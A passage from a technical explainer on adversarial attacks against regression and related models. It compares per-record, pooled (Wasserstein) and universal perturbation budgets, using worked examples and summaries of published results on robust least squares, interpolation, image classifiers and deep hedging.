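The size of the attack is also unclear. For the attack that gave 51.40, Legashev and colleagues print ε as 1 to the power of −10, presumably meaning 10⁻¹⁰. Even a change that small could matter, because one input is the received power in watts, which is also a tiny number. If nobody rescaled the inputs, 10⁻¹⁰ may have been a large change to the power but a negligible one to the distance.

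The worst case may be higher than 51.40. If the attack raised every prediction equally and the clean errors average zero, the shift was √12.89 ≈ 3.6 decibels. An attacker who knew the true values could push each prediction away from its true value within the same limit. With a mean absolute error of about 5, typical for a model this accurate, the mean squared error would reach about 87.

### How much harm can no model avoid?

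The results so far concern particular models, whereas *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* derives the best guarantee any method can achieve when only the smoothness of the true relationship is known. It measures the error under the worst perturbation of each record and then averages these errors, so each record again has its own limit.

Suppose there are N training records with d variables, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. Let s describe the smoothness, where s = 1 roughly means a limited slope and larger values mean a smoother curve. Up to constant factors, the best guarantee for the squared error is

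ε^(2 × min(1, s)) + N^(−2s/(2s+d)).

The first term is the error caused by the attack. It comes from the true relationship, since even a perfect model gives a different answer when an attack changes the record, so more training data do not reduce it. The second term is the error that remains without an attack because the training data are finite and noisy.

Below a certain ε, the attack term is the smaller of the two and the attack makes little difference. For s of at least 1, this threshold is about N^(−s/(2s+d)). With s = 2 and d = 4, it is 0.1 for 10,000 training records and about 0.03 for a million. The threshold falls because a more accurate model has less error of its own, so a smaller attack can add a comparable amount. These thresholds are rough because the formula leaves out constants.

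The formula is the same whether the attacker can move all the variables or only one, even though the choice of variables made a large difference in the winery example. The formula doesn't reflect this difference because the theory allows for functions that are equally steep in every direction, and it leaves out constant factors, where the difference between a useful variable and a useless one would appear.

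### The cost of fitting the training data exactly

Large neural networks often interpolate, meaning they reproduce their training data exactly or almost exactly, including the noise. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, show that interpolation is harmful under attack, although it can be harmless for ordinary predictions.

Suppose one house in the training data sold for far more than it was worth. A model that interpolates, meaning it fits every training record exactly, has to predict that price for a house with the same features, even if it predicts sensible prices for slightly different ones. An attacker can change another house's features to match those of the overpriced one. If the limit on that change allows a match with several training records, the attacker can choose the one with the largest error.

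The number of training records within reach is roughly Nε^d. When this number is well below 1, interpolation adds an error proportional to it. Once the number reaches about 1, the added error no longer shrinks towards zero, and beyond that the error grows slowly, like the logarithm of Nε^d. More data can therefore make an interpolating model easier to attack, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. With two variables and ε = 0.01, Nε^d is 0.1 for 1,000 training records and 10 for 100,000.

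They tested this on artificial data with one input variable, where they could find the worst perturbation by trying a dense grid of values. The table gives median squared errors over 100 repetitions with 80 training records.

| Method | No attack | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth local curve | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same curve, forced to within 0.3 of every training value | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local curve through every training value | 0.093 | 0.827 |
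| Copying the nearest training value | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Neural network through every training value | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The curves in the first two rows differ only at the training points, so they are equally accurate without an attack, but the second has three times the attacked error. Peng and Yang acknowledge that nobody would use such a curve in practice. The curve also shows why a gradient attack gives only a lower bound on the attacked error. An isolated spike doesn't affect the gradient next to it, so the attack can miss the spike.

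More training data had the predicted effect on another of the artificial curves. With ε = 0.1, going from 80 to 300 training records lowered the smooth curve's error under attack from 0.191 to 0.121, but raised that of the local curve through every training value from 1.233 to 2.246.

Peng and Yang then trained a neural network to predict the fuel economy of cars from their weight and horsepower, using 300 cars for training and 92 for testing. Between 30 and 1,000 passes through the training data, the ordinary squared error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681, while the attacked error at ε = 0.1 rose from 1.313 to 3.042. The last figure has a standard error of about 1.2, but the direction of the change fits the theory. The increase was smaller with seven variables, which also fits because 300 × 0.1² is 3 while 300 × 0.1⁷ is nearly zero. However, the sets of variables also differ in how informative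 they are.

The theory's negative result applies only to large networks whose squared errors, summed over the whole training set, stay below a fixed multiple of the noise variance. A network whose training is stopped early fits the data much less closely, so the result does not cover it.

In linear regression, interpolation can even be the robust choice. When there are more variables than training records, many lists of coefficients fit the training data exactly. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* proves that the one with the smallest ‖β‖* also minimises the worst-case error on the training records, as long as ε stays below a threshold that can be computed from the data. Its residuals are all zero, so its worst-case error there is just ε²‖β‖*². On new records, an attack can raise its RMSE by at most ε‖β‖*. However, this protection depends on minimising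 the norm that matches the attack. If the model has the smallest ℓ2 norm but the attacker has an ℓ∞ limit, the bound grows with the square root of the number of variables, which is a factor of ten for 100 variables.

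## What changes when the limit applies to the group as a whole?

In the example with three records, each perturbation had its own ℓ2 limit of 0.1, and the worst total deviation was 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.2. When the limit applies to the whole group, the attacker can change one record more by changing another less. For a fair comparison, let the root mean square (RMS) size of the three perturbations be at most 0.1. Three perturbations of size 0.1 meet this limit exactly, so the original attack is still allowed, but another one produces a larger total deviation.

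The squares of the three perturbation sizes s₁, s₂ and s₃ can add up to at most 3 × 0.1² = 0.03. The gradient lengths are 5, 5 and 2, so to first order the total deviation is 5s₁ + 5s₂ + 2s₃. It is largest when the sizes are proportional to the gradient lengths, which gives sizes of 0.118, 0.118 and 0.047. The deviations are then 0.59, 0.59 and 0.09, and their total is √(0.03 × 54) = 1.27.

An attacker who wants the largest sum of squared deviations should instead put the whole budget into the most sensitive records. The sum is 25s₁² + 25s₂² + 4s₃², so each unit of budget adds 25 if used on record 1 or 2, but only 4 if used on record 3. Putting it all into record 1 allows a perturbation of size √0.03 = 0.173 and a deviation of 0.87. The sum of squares is then 0.75, compared with 0.54 when each record has its own budget. Dividing the budget between records 1 and 2 gives the same sum because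 they are equally sensitive, but if one were even slightly more sensitive, it should get the whole budget.

### Spreading and concentrating

Whether the attacker should spread the budget over many records depends on two exponents. Suppose the budget limits the sum of sᵢ^p and the attacker wants a large sum of |dᵢ|^a. Let tᵢ = sᵢ^p be the budget used on record i. The harm to that record is then proportional to tᵢ^(a/p). When a is smaller than p, each additional unit of budget used on a record does less harm than the last, so the attacker should spread the budget over every record that responds at all. When a is larger than p, each additional unit does more harm, so the attacker should put the whole budget on the most sensitive record. When a equals p, the harm per unit is constant for each record, and the whole budget should still go to the most sensitive one unless there is a tie.

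The RMS limit has p = 2, so the attacker spreads the perturbation across records to maximize the total deviation (a = 1) and concentrates it to maximize the total squared deviation (a = 2). If the limit applies to the mean size instead (p = 1), the attacker concentrates the perturbation even for the total deviation. Putting the whole 0.3 into record 1 moves its prediction by 1.5.

The attacker needs a third plan if the goal is to move as many predictions as possible by at least a success threshold of 0.25. If each record has its own budget, records 1 and 2 reach the threshold, but record 3 can move by only 0.2. With a pooled budget, the attacker can perturb records 1 and 2 by only the 0.05 they need and give the largest perturbation, 0.125, to record 3, the least sensitive. The squared sizes add up to 0.021, which is within the limit, and all three predictions reach the threshold.

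Under an RMS limit, pooling multiplies the worst-case total deviation by the ratio of the RMS gradient length to the mean gradient length. This ratio is 4.24/4 = 1.06 in the example and exactly 1 for a linear model, since every record has the same gradient. If one record in a hundred is twenty times as sensitive as the others, the ratio is 1.88. Pooling therefore matters most for models that are steep in a few places and flat elsewhere.

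### Robust least squares

El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997) solved the pooled problem for linear regression long before anyone attacked a neural network. In *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, they looked for the coefficients with the smallest worst-case error when the data are unknown but bounded. They wanted to protect a model against bad data, but they first had to find the worst data for given coefficients, which is the attacker's problem.

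Let r be the list of residuals of n records and E the matrix whose rows are the perturbations e₁, …, eₙ. The pooled limit is

√(‖e₁‖² + … + ‖eₙ‖²) ≤ ρ,

where the left side is called the Frobenius norm of E. The attack changes the residuals from r to r − Eβ, and

‖r − Eβ‖ ≤ ‖r‖ + ‖Eβ‖ ≤ ‖r‖ + ρ‖β‖.

The first step is the triangle inequality. For the second, each entry of Eβ is a product eᵢ·β, which is at most ‖eᵢ‖‖β‖ in absolute value, so the squares of these entries add up to at most ρ²‖β‖². The attacker reaches the bound with

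eᵢ = −ρ × (rᵢ/‖r‖) × (β/‖β‖).

All the records move parallel to β, each in proportion to its residual. The new residuals are rᵢ × (1 + ρ‖β‖/‖r‖), so the worst attack enlarges every error by the same percentage. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (Bertsimas and Copenhaver, 2014) proves a more general version for other norms and shows that the worst-case error isn't a simple sum like ‖r‖ + ρ‖β‖ for every kind of limit.

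The two records from the previous section, with residuals 3 and 4, show how much the division of the budget matters. Here ‖β‖ is still 2, and ρ is now 1.

| Division of the budget | Sizes | Residuals after the attack | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 and 0 | 3 and 4 | 25 |
| Everything on the first record | 1 and 0 | 5 and 4 | 41 |
| Everything on the second record | 0 and 1 | 3 and 6 | 45 |
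| Equal | 0.71 and 0.71 | 4.41 and 5.41 | 48.8 |
| In proportion to the residuals | 0.6 and 0.8 | 4.2 and 5.6 | 49 |

The aggregate sums squared errors, so an attack changes it through both the squared deviations and the product of each record's residual and deviation. The squared deviations add up to 4 however the attacker divides the budget. The product grows only in proportion to the deviation, so the attacker gains more from it by spreading the budget. If the model fits every record perfectly, the product is zero and any division of the budget is equally good.

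The best division is barely better than an equal one, 49 compared with 48.8, which is fairly typical of linear regression. Under an RMS limit of δ, the strongest attack raises the root mean squared error (RMSE) by exactly δ‖β‖. If each input has its own budget of δ instead, the formula for the squared error is nearly the same, except that the mean absolute error replaces the RMSE in the middle term. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, the mean absolute error is about 0.8 times the RMSE, and pooling makes the attacked RMSE at most 5.5% higher than own budgets would. The difference is greater with a few very large residuals, but it never exceeds 41%. Testing a linear model against own budgets therefore shows most of what an RMS limit of the same size would do.

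### One budget per column

An attacker may also have a separate budget for each input variable, for example if each column of a table comes from a different supplier and the attacker can falsify each supplier's figures only so much in total. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, solved this problem for linear regression. If the changes to column j, over all the records, have an ℓ2 norm of at most cⱼ, the worst residual norm is

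‖r‖ + c₁|β₁| + c₂|β₂| + …

with one term for each column. In the example, suppose the coefficients are 1.2 and 1.6, which gives the same ‖β‖ of 2, and the attacker has a budget of 0.5 for each column. The residual norm rises from 5 to 5 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 6.4, and the sum of squares from 25 to 41. Within each column, the attacker again changes the records in proportion to their residuals.

The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) calls these limits uncoupled because changing one variable does not affect the limits on the others. The name can be misleading, since the records within a column do share a limit. Xu and colleagues also allow joint limits on the columns, and a single Frobenius limit on the whole table recovers El Ghaoui and Lebret's result.

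Choosing coefficients to minimise these worst cases leads to well-known statistical methods. One budget for the whole table adds a penalty proportional to ‖β‖, as in Tikhonov regularisation. Equal budgets for each column add a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients, which gives the Lasso. The Lasso sets some coefficients to exactly zero, so an attacker gains nothing by falsifying those columns. Xu and colleagues argue that a coefficient is essentially nonzero only if its variable stays relevant under every allowed disturbance.

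According to *Robust Least Squares Methods Under Bounded Data Uncertainties* (2013), methods that protect a model by minimising its worst-case error usually perform unsatisfactorily on average.

### Moving a whole data set

For neural networks, researchers usually describe a pooled budget with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the records in one set must move to turn it into another. For two sets of n records, it is the p-th root of the average p-th power of the distances between paired records, using the one-to-one pairing that makes this value smallest. With p = 1 it is the mean distance between paired records, with p = 2 the RMS distance, and with p = ∞ the largest distance. An attack limited by a Wasserstein distance is called a distributional attack.

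The pairing with the smallest distance doesn't have to match each record with its own altered version. If an attacker swaps the complete records of two houses, including their true values, the set is unchanged and the distance is zero. For small attacks, though, this pairing normally does match each record with its own altered version, so the limit applies to the combined change across all records.

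Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, adapt a theorem that gives both the damage and the division of the budget when the limit δ is small. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the harm to record i and ‖gᵢ‖* its length in the dual norm, and choose q so that 1/p + 1/q = 1. Their Theorem 4.1 states that the average harm rises by about δΥ, where

Υ = ((1/n) Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖*^q)^(1/q),

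and that the attacker achieves this by giving record i a perturbation of size

δ × (‖gᵢ‖*/Υ)^(q−1).

Each perturbation has the same direction as in an attack on that record alone. Only its size depends on the other records, through a single number, Υ. For the three invented records, with δ = 0.1 and an attacker who wants to raise all the predictions, the rule gives these sizes.

| Limit | Records 1 and 2 | Record 3 | Total deviation |
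|---|---|---|---|
| p = ∞ (largest size) | 0.100 each | 0.100 | 1.20 |
| p = 4 | 0.107 each | 0.079 | 1.23 |
| p = 2 (RMS size) | 0.118 each | 0.047 | 1.27 |
| p = 1.5 | 0.128 each | 0.021 | 1.32 |
| p close to 1 (mean size) | 0.150 each | 0 | 1.50 |

Giving each record its own budget is the limiting case p = ∞. As p grows, q approaches 1 and the exponent q − 1 approaches zero, so every record gets a perturbation of the same size δ, regardless of its gradient. Υ then becomes the ordinary mean of the gradient lengths, and the damage is the average over n separate attacks. As p approaches 1, the whole budget goes to the most sensitive records.

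The theorem also agrees with robust least squares. If the harm is the squared error of a linear model, the gradient has length 2|rᵢ|‖β‖, so with p = 2 the perturbations are proportional to the residuals. The predicted harm is a bit low because the theorem is a first-order result. In the example with residuals 3 and 4, it gives a sum of squares of 45, while the exact worst case is 49.

The theorem doesn't help with squared deviations. Their gradients are all zero before the attack, so Υ is zero and the formula predicts no damage. The attacker's gain of 0.75 in the first example is entirely a second-order effect. Bai and colleagues state the theorem for classifiers, where an attack can't change the true label, and mention in a footnote that it can be adapted to regression with a different notion of distance. If the attacker changes only the inputs and not the true values, the formula needs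 no change.

To use the rule, the attacker has to know Υ, which depends on the gradients of all n records. An attacker who sees records one at a time, as in *INTARG*, would have to guess Υ from the records seen so far.

### Image classifiers under a pooled budget

The largest tests of pooled budgets are on image classifiers, not regression models. Bai and colleagues attacked leading networks for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. Developers had trained these networks to resist attacks that give each image its own budget. The table shows the average share of images that the networks still classified correctly. The limit is 8/255 of the brightness range in the ℓ∞ column and 0.5 in the ℓ2 column.

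| Budget and objective | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| Own budgets, AutoAttack (a standard combination of attacks) | 57.7% | 75.8% |
| Pooled (p = 2), cross-entropy | 61.3% | 74.6% |
| Pooled (p = 2), DLR | 79.0% | 78.7% |
| Pooled (p = 2), ReDLR | 45.5% | 61.7% |

Cross-entropy, DLR and ReDLR are different measures of how wrong a classification is. Any attack that keeps each image within its own budget also satisfies the pooled limit, so the worst pooled attack can't leave accuracy higher than the worst attack with separate budgets. The accuracies of 61.3% and 79.0% therefore show that two of the searches failed to find the worst attack. Cross-entropy keeps rising after the network makes a mistake, so an attacker who maximizes it wastes budget on images that are already misclassified. ReDLR is zero for those images, which leaves the budget for the others, and attacks using it lowered accuracy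 to 12 to 14 points below the level for separate budgets.

The first-order formula also gives quick estimates of the accuracy under attack, about 50 times faster than running an attack. The estimates are reliable only for small δ. When each input had its own budget of 8/255, the supposed lower bound on accuracy was above the measured accuracy for some networks.

Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, handle the two decisions in a pooled attack separately. For each image, they first search for the nearest version that the network misclassifies. The distance to that version is the amount of the shared limit that the error would use. They then use a linear program to select as many errors as the limit allows. With one candidate per image, this means selecting the errors with the smallest distances first, as in the threshold example with three records.

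The program can split an image, giving part of its weight to one altered version and the rest to another. A real attacker can't do this, but it makes little difference because the program always has a solution that splits at most one image in the set.

On one CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 84.6% and a limit of 8/255, the strongest attacks they tried gave the following results.

| Limit | Accuracy under attack |
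|---|---|
| Largest change (p = ∞, own budgets) | 55.5% |
| RMS change (p = 2) | 25.2% |
| Mean change (p = 1) | 12.9% |

On the same network, the method Bai and colleagues introduced in 2023 left the accuracy at 46.7% for p = 2. Their results therefore greatly understated the damage a pooled budget allows. The gradient at an image measures how quickly the harm grows there, but an attacker who counts errors needs to know how large a change would cause the next error.

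Le and colleagues also prove that which of two models does better can depend on how harm is measured. A classifier with perfect accuracy under attack can have a higher worst-case cross-entropy than one with accuracy near zero. Regression models could likewise rank differently by worst-case squared error than by the share of predictions beyond a threshold.

How much of this carries over to regression depends on the aggregate. If the attacker wants many predictions to pass a threshold, any budget used on a prediction that has already passed is wasted, as with a classifier, so pooling can make a large difference. If the attacker wants a large total deviation, no budget is wasted in this way, and the gain from pooling depends only on how unequal the gradients are. The fall from 55.5% to 25.2% is therefore little guide to the gain in that case.

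### Training against a pooled attack

A network can also train on the results of pooled attacks. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, did this with five CIFAR-10 classifiers that already resisted attacks with a separate budget for each image. Networks learn from small batches of images, here 512 at a time, but a pooled budget depends on the whole training set. They therefore estimated Υ from a random tenth of the data and gave each batch a budget in proportion to its own sensitivity. Dividing the budget among batches this way made the attack weaker than a fully pooled one. Depending on the network, it did between half and nearly all of the extra damage that pooling adds.

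After at most 20 further passes through the training data, accuracy under a pooled attack with p = 2 rose by 1.2 to 9.7 percentage points across the five networks, while clean accuracy fell by 1.0 to 3.6 points. Under attacks with a separate budget for each input, accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points on the two networks that had trained only on the original images, but fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points on the three that had trained on additional images. The abstract's claim that the original robustness to such attacks is maintained is therefore slightly overstated.

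A more serious reason for caution is that the improvement was measured with the 2023 attack. Experiments by Le and colleagues show that this attack can leave accuracy far above the true worst case. The networks certainly became better at resisting it, but a stronger attack might reveal a smaller gain.

### The hedging experiments

The closest test to regression comes from finance. A bank that sells an option, a contract whose payout depends on a future share price, can hedge, or protect itself, by trading the shares. In deep hedging, a neural network receives the prices so far and outputs how many shares to hold. In *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, He, Sutter and Gonon (2025) attacked such networks with a pooled budget. The output is a continuous number, as in regression, but there is no true value to compare it with, so they measured the damage by the bank's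 losses.

Each record is a simulated price path. The size of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to the price on any day, and the limit applies to all the paths together. He et al. adapted the allocation rule for repeated steps, and in their stronger version the attacker adjusts each path's budget and the direction of its perturbation separately. When the RMS size of the perturbations exceeds the pooled limit, the attacker shrinks all of them by the same factor. If the RMS size is 0.15 and the limit is 0.1, every perturbation shrinks by a third. The printed formula for this step has "max" where it needs "min", so it would enlarge small attacks and leave oversized ones unchanged.

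The measure of loss is the conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst share of the paths. The table shows results for attacks on prices from the Heston model, a standard simulator in which volatility also varies at random. The last column scales up the rise at δ = 0.01 in proportion to δ, as a first-order estimate would.

| δ | Loss | Rise | Rise extrapolated from δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
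| 0 | 1.93 | – | – |
| 0.01 | 1.96 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 2.14 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 2.45 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 4.58 | 2.65 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 8.07 | 6.15 | 1.81 |

At δ = 0.1 the loss is 27% higher than without an attack, and at 0.5 it is more than four times as high. The linear estimate is good up to about 0.05, but at 0.5 it predicts less than a third of the actual increase in loss.

Letting the attacker change the volatility as well as the price should never reduce the worst loss. But at δ = 0.5, attacking both gave a loss of only 7.74, compared with 8.07 for the price alone. The search must have missed the maximum, as the attack by Gupta and colleagues probably did on the wine data.

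Pooling the budget probably matters a good deal here because the loss is a conditional value at risk, which depends only on the worst share of paths. The other paths have zero gradients, so the allocation rule assigns them no budget. If the measure covers the worst 5% of paths, an attacker with an RMS limit of δ can move each of those paths √20 ≈ 4.5 times as far as if every path had its own limit of δ. But the main results compare pooled attacks only with each other, so they don't show how much of the damage is due to pooling.

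He and colleagues then trained networks on a mixture of clean and attacked paths. With only 5,000 training paths, the average loss on a million new, unattacked paths was 2.86, compared with 6.21 for ordinary training. With 100,000 paths, the two methods were almost equal, at about 1.95. The advantage persisted when they changed the simulator's parameters by up to 10%. A likely explanation comes from robust least squares. In linear regression, preparing for a pooled attack is the same as adding a penalty on the coefficients, and penalties help most when data are scarce. The hedging network may therefore have overfitted less. If so, more ordinary regularisation might have helped too.

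They also tried the strategies on real share prices of five companies from 9 March 2020, shortly before the worst of that month's market crash. Training on attacked paths improved the result for all five companies when the simulator's parameters were fixed. When the parameters already varied over a wide range, it improved the result for three companies and very slightly worsened it for Amazon and Berkshire Hathaway. This is weak evidence either way, because there is only one price path per company and the period was very unusual.

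### Who has an average limit?

Some attackers have a pooled budget. For example, someone who bribes surveyors to misstate floor areas may have a fixed sum to spend and have to pay more for larger misstatements. If the bribe is proportional to the size of the misstatement, the right limit is on the mean change (p = 1). If large misstatements require disproportionately large bribes, a larger p fits better. A pooled limit also suits cases where the operator checks only summary figures, such as the average difference between two weather services over a month.

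A limit on the whole group can also describe uncertainty when there is no attacker. A hedging model's simulated paths never exactly match the real market, and the difference may be tiny on most days and enormous during a crash. A limit on the average difference allows for this, whereas applying the same small limit to every path would rule out the crash.

An average limit is far too loose when somebody inspects each record. With n records and an RMS limit of δ, an attacker can change one record by √n × δ by leaving the others unchanged. The flight data have 739,891 test records, so an RMS limit of 0.1 standard deviations would let an attacker change one flight's speed by 86 standard deviations. A limit of the same size on the mean would allow almost 74,000. Even the simplest range check would catch either change. In the experiments by Le and colleagues, the candidate images could differ from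 the originals by up to 32/255, which is four times the nominal limit and an eighth of the brightness range. A person might well notice that, although researchers usually justify the nominal limit of 8/255 on the grounds that such changes are hard to see.

Whether the attacker makes a very large change to one record depends on how the deviations are combined. When the attacker maximizes the total deviation under an RMS limit, the size of each record's perturbation is proportional to its gradient, so a record is changed enormously only if the model is enormously sensitive to it. When the attacker maximizes squared deviations or the maximum deviation, the attacker does best by putting the whole perturbation on one record, and the computed worst case may be an attack that nobody could carry out.

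A limit on the average also lets the attacker change the original records more when harmless records are added. Suppose three more records join the example and the model's predictions for them never change. With an RMS limit of 0.1 over all six, the squared sizes may add up to 0.06 instead of 0.03. The attacker uses all of this on the original records, and the total deviation rises from 1.27 to 1.80. A limit on the total stays the same when records are added, and it is the better choice when the attacker has a fixed amount of money or time.

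For many real systems, the most sensible model is probably a pooled budget combined with a cap on each record. The budget represents the attacker's total resources, and the cap represents the size of change that a check on a single record would catch. If the RMS limit is 0.1 and the cap is 0.5, the attacker can change at most 4% of the records by the full amount, because 0.04 × 0.5² = 0.1². To first order, an attacker who wants large squared deviations does best by changing the 4% of records with the longest gradients.

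## What changes when every record gets the same perturbation?

With a common perturbation, the attacker picks a single e, and the model receives xᵢ + e for every record i. The attacker therefore cannot decide how much to change each record separately, as it can with a pooled budget.

An attacker may have to use the same perturbation for every record because the records don't exist yet. For example, someone who tampers with a thermometer so that it reads one degree too high changes every later record by that amount. A sticker on a camera lens also stays the same whatever the camera sees. Or the attacker may be unable to see the records. Millán Santos, Manoj and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Power Allocation*, attack a network that sets transmission powers from the positions of mobile phones. An attacker would have to impersonate parts of the phone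 network to learn those positions precisely, because listening in gives only a rough location.

Another reason to use a common perturbation is to save computation. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on intrusion detection, points out that finding a separate perturbation for every input takes a lot of computation in large applications. A common perturbation can take longer to compute at first. In the radio study, the faster of two methods took 358 seconds to compute one for a single cell of the network, while a one-step attack on individual records took 2 seconds. But the attacker does this only once, and can then add the result to any number of new records.

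A physical object such as a billboard looks larger as the car approaches, so a pattern e on it isn't quite a common perturbation. If the matrix Tᵢ scales and places the pattern in image i, the deviation is about gᵢ·(Tᵢe) = (Tᵢᵀgᵢ)·e. The calculations below therefore still work if Tᵢᵀgᵢ replaces the gradient gᵢ.

### From changed labels to deviations

The idea of applying the same perturbation to every input comes from work on image classifiers. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues looked for one small perturbation that changes the label a classifier gives to most natural images. They measured it by its fooling rate, the share of images whose label changes.

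*UniAda* adapts this to regression by requiring the deviation to exceed a threshold for most records. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu, 2018) proposes a more general version, the generalised fooling rate. It takes any score that normally compares predictions with the truth, uses it to compare attacked predictions with clean ones, and reports how far the score falls below its maximum. For a model that estimates distances, one such score is the share of pixels whose estimate is within a factor of 1.25 of the correct distance. The generalised fooling rate is then the share of pixels whose estimate changes by more than that factor under attack. Like other threshold measures, both definitions ignore how far a prediction moves.

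They also ignore direction, which matters more here than with separate perturbations. In the three-record example, a sensor that reads the second variable 0.1 too high raises predictions 1 and 2 by 0.4 and 0.3 but lowers prediction 3 by 0.2. The attacker can't reverse the change for record 3 alone. The aggregate determines whether the fall in prediction 3 helps or hurts the attacker, and therefore which common perturbation is best.

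### The best perturbation for three records

To first order, the shared perturbation e gives record i a deviation of gᵢ·e. If the gradients gᵢ are the rows of a matrix G, the product Ge contains all n deviations.

For the sum of squared deviations, the attacker has to make the ℓ2 length of Ge as large as possible. Under an ℓ2 limit ε, the solution is ε times the top right singular vector of G, the direction that G stretches most. Gupta and colleagues used the same construction for one record with several outputs, whereas here each row belongs to a different record. In the example,

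GᵀG = [25 24; 24 29],

with the semicolon separating the two rows. Its largest eigenvalue is 51.08, so a limit of 0.1 allows a sum of squares of 0.01 × 51.08 = 0.511.

The signed sum is simpler because the deviations add up to (g₁ + g₂ + g₃)·e. The attacker therefore moves every record along the summed gradient (7, 5). Its length is 8.60, and the total rises by 0.86.

The sum of absolute deviations has no such direct formula. If the attacker knew which predictions would fall, they could reverse the signs of those records' gradients and perturb every record in the direction of the new sum. They can instead try every combination of signs and keep the one with the longest sum. Three records require only four combinations, since reversing all the signs at once doesn't change the sum's length. The best one reverses record 3, which gives a sum of (7, 9), a length of 11.40 and a total absolute deviation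 of 1.14.

| Aggregate | Direction of e | Deviations | Result | With separate perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | (0.68, 0.74) | 0.50, 0.49, −0.15 | 0.511 | 0.54 |
| Sum of absolute values | (0.61, 0.79) | 0.50, 0.48, −0.16 | 1.14 | 1.20 |
| Signed sum | (0.81, 0.58) | 0.48, 0.50, −0.12 | 0.86 | 1.20 |

With 200 records there are 2¹⁹⁹ sign combinations, too many to try. Instead, the attacker can start with any perturbation, see which predictions fall, reverse the gradients for those records, and add up all the gradients again. The new sum gives the direction of the next perturbation, and the attacker repeats these steps until the signs stop changing. The total never falls from one round to the next, but the procedure may stop at a local maximum. In the example, it gets from the best perturbation for the signed sum to the best one for the sum of absolute values in one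 round.

### When the gradients disagree

With a shared perturbation, the signed sum loses 28%, while the other two aggregates lose only about 5%. The gradients of records 1 and 2 point in nearly the same direction, and the gradient of record 3 points roughly the other way, so a perturbation that raises predictions 1 and 2 lowers prediction 3. That fall reduces the signed sum, but it adds to a sum of squares or absolute values just as a rise would. Those two aggregates lose a little because the gradients are not exactly parallel.

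For squared deviations, the singular values of G measure the disagreement exactly. Separate perturbations achieve ε² times the sum of the squared singular values, which equals the sum of the squared gradient lengths and is 54 in the example. A common perturbation achieves only ε² times the largest squared singular value, 51.08. If one singular value is much larger than the others, a common perturbation is almost as effective as separate ones.

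*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) gives some evidence of this from image classifiers. It combines the perturbations computed for individual images into one matrix and examines its singular values. When the singular values fell quickly, a random mixture of the first five singular vectors fooled the classifier on 36% of images on average. When they fell more slowly, such a mixture fooled it on only 1.7%.

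At one extreme, a linear model has the same gradient at every record, so a common perturbation causes the same deviations as the best separate ones. At the other extreme, the gradients all have length 1 but point in random, unrelated directions. The sum of n such gradients is typically about √n long instead of n, so a common perturbation achieves only about 1/√n of the signed total that separate perturbations would, which is 1% for 10,000 records.

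A common perturbation of a linear model can still be much weaker than separate ones if harm is measured as squared error against the truth. Suppose the earlier pair of records, where the attacker could move either prediction by 1, had residuals of −3 and 4 instead of 3 and 4. Separate perturbations would still raise the mean squared error from 12.5 to 20.5. A common perturbation moves both predictions in the same direction, so it improves one of them. The most harmful one changes the residuals to −2 and 5, for a mean squared error of 14.5. In ordinary least squares with a constant term, the residuals on the training data always average zero, so a biased sensor adds only the square of the prediction shift to the mean squared error on that data.

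### Larger models

For a deep network, the stacked matrix can be very large. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, stack the Jacobians of a hidden layer of an image classifier for 64 images and estimate that storing the result would take about 30 terabytes. They use the power method to avoid storing the matrix, since it needs only the products of the matrix and its transpose with single vectors. Each round multiplies the current perturbation by the matrix, raises the absolute values of the resulting entries to a power while keeping their signs, multiplies by the transpose, and rescales. With squared deviations and an ℓ2 limit, the method finds the top singular vector. With absolute deviations, the middle step keeps only the signs, and the method becomes the sign-reversing procedure above.

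An attacker can also find the shared perturbation e by taking gradient steps over small batches of records. The gradient of the total harm with respect to e is the sum of the gradients at the individual perturbed records. At each step, the attacker averages these gradients over a new batch, changes e slightly, and clips e to the limit. Because the attacker recalculates the gradients as e changes, this method works better than the first-order formulas when the model is strongly curved, though it can still get stuck at a local maximum.

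*UniAda* uses batches of five video frames and goes through each video 250 times. To push an output upwards, it minimises the sum over all frames of

½ exp(−dᵢ/2).

The exponential gives more weight to frames whose predictions have moved less, so the attacker concentrates on those frames. This effect is probably mild for steering. If the model's output is in radians, a frame whose prediction has moved by 30 degrees still has 77% of the weight of one whose prediction hasn't moved, so the objective is close to a plain signed sum.

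### Will it work on records the attacker hasn't seen?

An attacker who builds a perturbation for record 1 alone gets (0.06, 0.08). This moves prediction 2 by 0.48, close to its maximum of 0.5, but moves prediction 3 by −0.16. The perturbation works on a new record only to the extent that that record's gradient resembles those the attacker used.

A common perturbation may also seem more effective than it is when tested on the records used to build it. With random gradients again, but now 25 records, the best common perturbation raises those 25 predictions by an average of a fifth of what separate perturbations would achieve, but only because the attacker fitted it to them. Its average effect on new records is zero. A test therefore needs one set of records to build the perturbation and another to measure its effect.

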